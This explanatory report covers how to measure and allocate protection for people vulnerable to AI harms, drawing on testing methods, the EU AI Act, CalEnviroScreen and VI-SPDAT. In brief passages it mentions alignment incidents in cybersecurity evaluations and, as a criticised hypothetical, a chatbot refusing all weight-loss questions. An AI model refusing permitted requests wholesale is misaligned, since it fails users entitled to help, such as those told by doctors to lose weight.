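Kempermann and colleagues used profiles with 14 factors, including age, income, health and family situation. If each factor had only three levels, there would be 3¹⁴, or almost 4.8 million, possible profiles. Weeber and colleagues gave each simulated user only one trait because testing every combination was computationally infeasible, and they still generated more than 10 million responses.

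Testing one trait at a time requires fewer tests but can miss the worst failures. Claude 3 Opus lost 0.8 points of accuracy for the more educated Iranian and 3.9 for the less educated American. Adding these losses would give an expected accuracy of about 91% for the less educated Iranian, but the actual figure was 69%.

*Pairwise testing*, a method from software testing, is a useful compromise. With 14 factors at three levels each, there are 819 pairs of values, but each profile contains 91 of them, and about 20 well-chosen profiles can include every pair. This would catch many failures like Claude's, though not those that occur only when three traits are combined.

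Checking hundreds of pairs also produces false alarms. If none of the 819 made any difference, a test with the usual 5% threshold would still flag about 41. The developer should retest the flagged pairs with new questions before changing the model.

The priority rule further reduces the number of groups to test, because the developer can drop those for which even a high failure rate would do little harm. The developer can also group people by what makes the advice dangerous. For example, someone with kidney disease and someone taking a particular drug may belong in the same test if the same diet would hurt both, whatever their age or nationality.

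### Whether catastrophic risks should come first

A developer's safety team could reasonably spend its time on risks that might kill millions instead. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk due to alignment problems from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

The priority rule can rank a rare harm above a common one. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a million deaths, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year, which is worse than the 50 serious harms to vulnerable users in the earlier example. If the chance is one in a million, the expected toll is one death a year. The comparison depends heavily on a guess, because nobody can measure such small chances from past events. The expert panel's estimates of catastrophic harm were far higher than either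 figure.

A developer can decide where the next $100,000 would prevent more harm without settling which risk is larger overall. The answer depends on what it already tests. If 20 teams are testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack and nobody is checking its diet advice for people with eating disorders, spending the money on the diet advice may well do more good. If the developer has no reliable test for catastrophic misuse, that test should come first, because a catastrophe can't be reversed and would also harm vulnerable users.

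## Using vulnerability in deployment decisions

When tests show that an AI system harms some people far more than others and the developer can't fix the fault, the developer can hold the system back, release it to some people first, or release it with extra protection. Organizations that use the system face similar choices. A vulnerability score could inform these decisions, but a score good enough to choose a district for a legal aid office may be too crude to decide whose bank transfers to delay.

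### What a score could change

| Option | What it changes | When a vulnerability score would favor it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Everyone's exposure | Many people would suffer severe harm that no available safeguard prevents |
| Staged release | Exposure, one group at a time | Nobody yet knows how the system affects vulnerable people |
| Extra safeguards | How often the system fails, or how much a failure costs | The harm depends on something a developer or bank can alter |
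| Human review | Errors, before they take effect | People depend on the decision and would struggle to appeal |
| Age checks | Children's exposure | The danger depends mainly on age |
| Compensation | Recovery | Victims can prove the harm and money can repair it |
| Aid to people or institutions | Sensitivity and adaptive capacity | The same weakness makes several AI harms worse |

An agency can also decide not to use AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) argues that too many US state leaders accept claims about AI's benefits and go straight to deciding how to use it. By 2024, 59% of state and local government employees said their agency had made an AI application available.

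In a staged release, a developer that starts with the least vulnerable users limits early harm but learns little about everyone else. If a smooth trial leads the developer to open the system to all, the full release becomes the first real test of how it affects vulnerable users. Adding a small, closely supervised group of vulnerable volunteers between the two stages would be safer.

A benefits agency could first run its software alongside caseworkers for a few months without letting the results affect payments. It could then let the software approve claims but send every proposed refusal to a caseworker. If the software approves 7,000 of 10,000 claims, 70% of claimants get a quick answer, and caseworkers review the other 3,000 claims before any are refused. This works only if caseworkers really check the refusals, which the agency can test by adding claims with known errors and counting how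 many the caseworkers catch.

Compensation often comes too late for people without savings. If software wrongly stops a man's disability benefit, continuing his payments during the appeal would help him more than a lump sum a year after he has lost his home.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Several provisions of the European Union's AI Act depend on who is vulnerable, though the Act doesn't require anyone to calculate a vulnerability score. Article 5(1)(b) (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system's objective or effect is to materially distort someone's behavior in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

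The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* give examples of AI that breaks the ban on exploiting vulnerable people, including scams aimed at older people and software that targets residents of poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory loans. The guidelines do not count loneliness as a vulnerability because anyone can experience it. A chatbot that exploits lonely adults would therefore fall outside this ban, although it could still break the Act's separate ban on manipulative techniques.

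Under the guidelines, accidental bias doesn't automatically count as exploiting people's vulnerabilities. But an organization does exploit them if it knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against a disadvantaged group, knows that significant harm is likely, and fails to correct the discrimination. An organization that measures who is harmed could therefore acquire a legal duty that a competitor avoids by not measuring. Regulators could remove the competitor's advantage by requiring all organizations to measure.

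The guidelines are non-binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German federal regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported in early 2026 that, a year after the Article 5 bans took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement of them.

The criteria in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* come closer to a vulnerability index. The Commission must consider them before it adds a use of AI to the Act's list of high-risk uses. They include:

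- whether people depend on the outcome and can't reasonably opt out
- whether they are in a weak position relative to the organization using the system, for example because of their knowledge, age or economic circumstances
- how easily someone can reverse the outcome
- what redress existing law provides
- how likely and how large the benefits are

Article 7 doesn't weight these criteria, so the Commission has to judge how to balance them. The criteria mostly describe people's situations rather than their traits. Oxford University Press (2024) notes on its blog that the Act's introductory recitals likewise link the vulnerability of benefit recipients and migrants to their dependence on public authorities.

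The European Commission's *Article 9* text requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to consider whether a system is likely to harm people under 18 and, "as appropriate, other vulnerable groups". Providers must also test the system against thresholds they set in advance. Article 9 doesn't require a separate threshold for each group, so a provider might approve a system based on its average performance.

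The European Commission's *Article 27* text requires some deployers, the organizations that use these systems, to assess a system before they first use it. The requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must identify the groups the system is likely to affect and the specific risks to each, and state what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. This assessment is the most natural place in the Act for data on savings, appeals and legal aid.

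The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as benefit decisions, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A private lender could therefore keep using an old credit-scoring system indefinitely. A major redesign to protect vulnerable borrowers would trigger the new duties, which gives the supplier a reason not to make one.

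### Whether the worst off should come first

Suppose new benefits software would save 900,000 claimants one day's wait each, but would wrongly refuse 5,000 others, who would each wait 100 days longer. Total waiting time would fall by 400,000 days, so an agency that counts every day equally would deploy it.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a *priority view*, on which helping people matters more the worse off they are. In this example, the software does more harm than good if a day lost by the 5,000 counts more than 1.8 times as much as a day saved for the others. Some extra weight is uncontroversial, because people suffer more on the hundredth day without money than on the first. The priority view also gives extra weight to equal suffering if it falls on someone whose life is already worse. People who reject that view might still object that the software harms the 5,000 for everyone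 else's convenience without their agreement.

A vulnerability score doesn't necessarily identify the worst off. A wealthy retired surgeon with early dementia may be very vulnerable to voice-cloning scams, while a man who sleeps on the street has almost nothing for a scammer to take. An agency that wants to put the worst off first needs to know how well off people are overall, as well as how vulnerable they are to one harm.

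An agency can also give priority to the 5,000 and still use the software. If caseworkers check every refusal, most of the 900,000 can still get a faster answer. The argument for priority supports delaying the software only when no such safeguard works.

### Objections to singling people out

Adults are entitled to take risks with their own money, and a bank that bars customers with high vulnerability scores from instant transfers treats them as less competent than other customers. This charge of paternalism is weaker if customers keep the final say. A bank could delay large payments to new recipients by a day and let customers switch the delay off. Since a fraudster would tell the victim to do that, the change should take effect only after several days. The objection hardly applies to benefit claimants, who never chose the software and lose no freedom when a caseworker checks it.

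Stigma is harder to avoid. A letter telling a woman that she is at high risk of fraud may embarrass her, and her children may start to question her other decisions. An agency can reduce this by tying help to a place or a transaction rather than a person, for example by opening a legal aid office to everyone in a district. But a district can also get a bad reputation, and insurers or employers might avoid it.

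Protecting vulnerable people can also deprive them of something they need. Suppose an AI tool that advises patients misses 5% of emergencies in a city and 10% in a remote county. City patients without the tool call a doctor, who misses 4%. The county has no doctor to call, and patients without the tool miss 30%. A regulator who looked only at the tool's error rate would withhold it from the county, where it would catch 20 more emergencies in every 100. Regulators should compare the tool with what people would otherwise have. The Commission's guidelines make a similar allowance by leaving assistive robots and health applications outside the Article 5(1)(b) ban unless they exploit people in ways likely to cause serious harm.

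To protect people with eating disorders, a chatbot company may have to identify which users have one. This can insult people it misidentifies, and it creates a record of people's health that an insurer or blackmailer might want. The Digital Omnibus lets companies process sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, to detect and correct bias if they meet strict conditions and delete the data afterwards. This permission doesn't cover classifying users in order to protect them. A less intrusive approach is to use what someone mentions in a conversation to make the answers there safer, without storing a label for that person.

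Age checks involve the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, 50,000 of them under 18, and uses software to estimate age from behavior. If the software spots 90% of the children but mistakes 5% of the adults for children, it will flag 45,000 children and 47,500 adults. More than half the people who then have to show identification will be adults, and some of them won't have any or won't want to share it.

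Fraudsters could use published scores to pick targets, and in the earlier fraud ring example, picking targets doubled the average loss. An agency can publish its method and broad district averages, keep household scores confidential, and let independent auditors check them. If it finds a bank with weak protections, it should tell the bank privately and set a deadline before publishing the finding, as security researchers do with software flaws. Secrecy gives only partial protection, because the lender in the Commission's example can find poor districts using only postcodes and public income figures.

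### Protecting everyone instead

Applying a safeguard to everyone avoids most of these problems because nobody has to calculate, store or publish a vulnerability score. It also protects vulnerable people whom the score would miss.

Suppose a bank has 20,000 customers, 100 of whom will lose $5,000 each to scam calls next year. As in the earlier survey example, the 20% of customers with the highest scores include 37 of the 100 victims. The table assumes that each safeguard stops every loss among the customers it covers.

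| Safeguard | Cost per customer | Net saving if only the top fifth get it | Net saving if everyone gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-day hold on large payments to new recipients | $2 | $177,000 | $460,000 |
| Advice call from a fraud specialist | $30 | $65,000 | −$100,000 |

Protecting everyone is better if the safeguard costs less than about $20 per customer. The bank could hold suspicious payments for all its customers and reserve the advice calls for those with high scores or those who ask.

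Galli and Novelli offer a more fundamental reason for universal safeguards. They argue that vulnerability is inherent in all interactions between humans and AI and varies with a system's design, whereas the AI Act mostly treats it as a trait or state of certain people. They would interpret the phrase "specific social situation" in Article 5(1)(b) to cover this broader kind of vulnerability, though the Commission's exclusion of loneliness suggests a narrower reading. Even if everyone is vulnerable to some degree, an agency with a limited budget still has to know where vulnerability is greatest.

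Universal safeguards can also harm people. If a chatbot refused all questions about losing weight, it would protect users with a history of anorexia but fail users whose doctors have told them to lose weight. Asking every user about past eating disorders, pregnancy and medicines before giving diet advice would be better for both groups, provided users answer honestly.

### When an index allocated money

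California uses a score like this to allocate large sums. Its CalEnviroScreen tool combines 21 variables on pollution, health and social conditions into a score for each census tract, so the score mixes exposure with vulnerability. The state designates the top quarter of tracts, home to about 10 million people, as disadvantaged. It reserves 25% of the proceeds from its carbon market, an estimated $525 million in 2021, for these tracts.

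Huynh, Chin and colleagues (2023), in *Potential for allocative harm in an environmental justice data tool*, recalculated the scores with different health measures, scaling and ways of combining the variables. They found that 16.1% of all tracts, about 1,300 of 8,035, could gain or lose their designation. Replacing percentile ranks with z-scores alone changed 5.3% of the designated tracts. A tract at the cutoff could move by 44 percentile ranks, compared with 18 for a tract at the 95th percentile, so the scores were least certain near the cutoff used to allocate money.

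Huynh and colleagues used funding records from 2017 to 2021 and the tool's previous version to estimate that designation raised a tract's funding by 104%, with a margin of error from 62% to 145%. That comes to $2.08 billion over four years for 2,007 tracts, or about $1 million each. They didn't test whether the designated tracts were the ones that suffered most, or whether the money helped.

Changing the index to help one disadvantaged group could hurt another. Adding kidney disease and cancer, which are sensible additions to an index of environmental health, would dilute the effect of low birth weight, which disproportionately affects Black infants, and tracts with large Black populations would lose their designation. The index measures respiratory illness by emergency visits for asthma, which undercounts immigrants who rarely use emergency rooms. Using survey data on chronic lung disease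 instead would designate more tracts where at least 30% of residents were born abroad.

An official could exploit this flexibility. Huynh and colleagues searched for settings that would favor a particular political party and found that they could shift designations by up to 39% in its favor or 34% against it. Huynh later told Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, that even without such motives, developers are "implicitly deciding who gets funding and who doesn't".

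By the time of the study, California had already decided to honor designations from both the current and the previous version of the tool. Huynh and colleagues calculate that this reduces the sensitivity to modelling choices by 40.7%. Adding their alternative model would bring the reduction to 71% and increase the number of designated tracts by about 10%. If the total budget stayed the same, each tract would get about 9% less on average, which seems reasonable in exchange for fewer arbitrary exclusions. They also suggest funding in tiers, or lotteries weighted by score and uncertainty. With either, a small change in method would no longer move a tract from no earmarked money to a full share.

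### Places, institutions and individuals

| Decision about | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Where to open a legal aid office | Ranks that survive reasonable changes to the index, and higher average losses in high-scoring districts |
| Institutions | Which banks to inspect | Measurements of each bank, and evidence that changing its policy reduces losses |
| Individuals | Whose transfers to delay | Scores that stay the same on a repeat test and predict losses accurately in every group, plus a way to contest them |

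An index that identifies vulnerable places misses vulnerable people who live outside them. Suppose a district has 20% of a state's population, and 30% of its residents have neither savings nor legal help, compared with 10% in the rest of the state. If those people are counted as vulnerable, the district contains only 43% of the state's vulnerable people, and 70% of its residents aren't vulnerable. A legal aid office there would still be useful, because people who don't need it won't come. Sending every household in the district $1,000 would miss most of the people who need the money.

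General disadvantage may also be a poor guide to a specific hazard. *Equitably allocating wildfire resilience investments for power grids* (2024) counted a Texas tract as vulnerable if it was in the top half for low-income residents and the top quarter for wildfire risk. About 11% of tracts qualified, slightly fewer than the 12.5% expected if poverty and wildfire risk were unrelated. A program that funded all the poorer tracts would therefore have spent most of its money outside the top quarter for wildfire risk.

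A regulator can often deal with an institution's vulnerability without a composite score. If a bank refuses most refunds and never holds a payment, the regulator can order it to change those policies without ranking its customers. If the order is a mistake, the bank loses some money and staff time, and its lawyers can object.

Mistakes about individuals can be much worse, as US homelessness services found. The US housing department requires communities to assess people who need housing, and Petry, Hill and colleagues report that many adopted a questionnaire called the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT). Its score helped decide who got scarce housing. *Reliability and Validity of the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT)* examined records for 1,495 people and found problems with the questionnaire's reliability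 and validity. Total scores did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services.

That result may understate the tool's accuracy. If high-scoring people got more help, the help could have kept them from returning and hidden a real difference in risk. Any AI vulnerability index will face the same difficulty once agencies act on it, so agencies should test it before using it to distribute aid. Other research found racial and gender bias in the scores, and the makers announced in December 2020 that they were phasing the tool out, according to the National Alliance to End Homelessness' *Looking Back at the VI-SPDAT Before Moving Forward* (2022). OrgCode, one of the makers, says that every time it tried to add race or gender to the criteria, it received advice that doing so would violate US fair housing law.

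An agency may therefore be unable to correct a biased score by adding the trait associated with the bias. In the EU, scores for individuals could also fall under the AI Act's ban on social scoring. For example, a bank that used a customer's scam-vulnerability score to refuse her a mortgage might be treating her unfavorably in an unrelated context, which Article 5(1)(c) restricts.

### Who owes the protection

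The people most vulnerable to AI harms usually have the least control over them, as the expert panel's ratings of responsibility suggested. The second widow could not change the voice-cloning software, her phone network or her bank's refund policy. It makes sense to assign each duty to whoever can reduce that part of the risk at the lowest cost. The software's developer can check that a speaker has agreed to the cloning, the phone company can block calls, the bank can hold payments, and only a government can guarantee legal aid.

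Being able to prevent harm doesn't in itself give an organization a reason to do so. In the earlier example, holding payments costs the bank $40,000 a year and prevents $500,000 in losses. If customers bear those losses, the bank saves nothing. If the bank has to refund customers, the hold saves it a net $460,000. But a refund rule also makes vulnerable customers more expensive to serve, so it should come with a ban on turning them away or a shared fund that spreads the cost across banks.

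Banks may object that guaranteed refunds make customers careless, and some might take more risks, though someone who believes her grandson is in jail is unlikely to be thinking about refund rules. Making each victim bear the first $100 would discourage carelessness, but that is a week's food money for a customer with $300 and would matter much less to one with $200,000. Having victims bear a small percentage of their savings instead would be fairer but harder to administer.

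Article 9 of the AI Act limits providers' duties to risks they can reduce through design, development or technical information. That is reasonable because a software company can't give benefit claimants savings or lawyers, but it leaves the deployer and the state to address much of their vulnerability. A benefits agency has an especially strong duty because claimants can't get their benefits elsewhere. To avoid a repeat of the Arkansas case, a state could specify in its contract with the vendor who must investigate complaints, how quickly, and who pays for people's care in the meantime.
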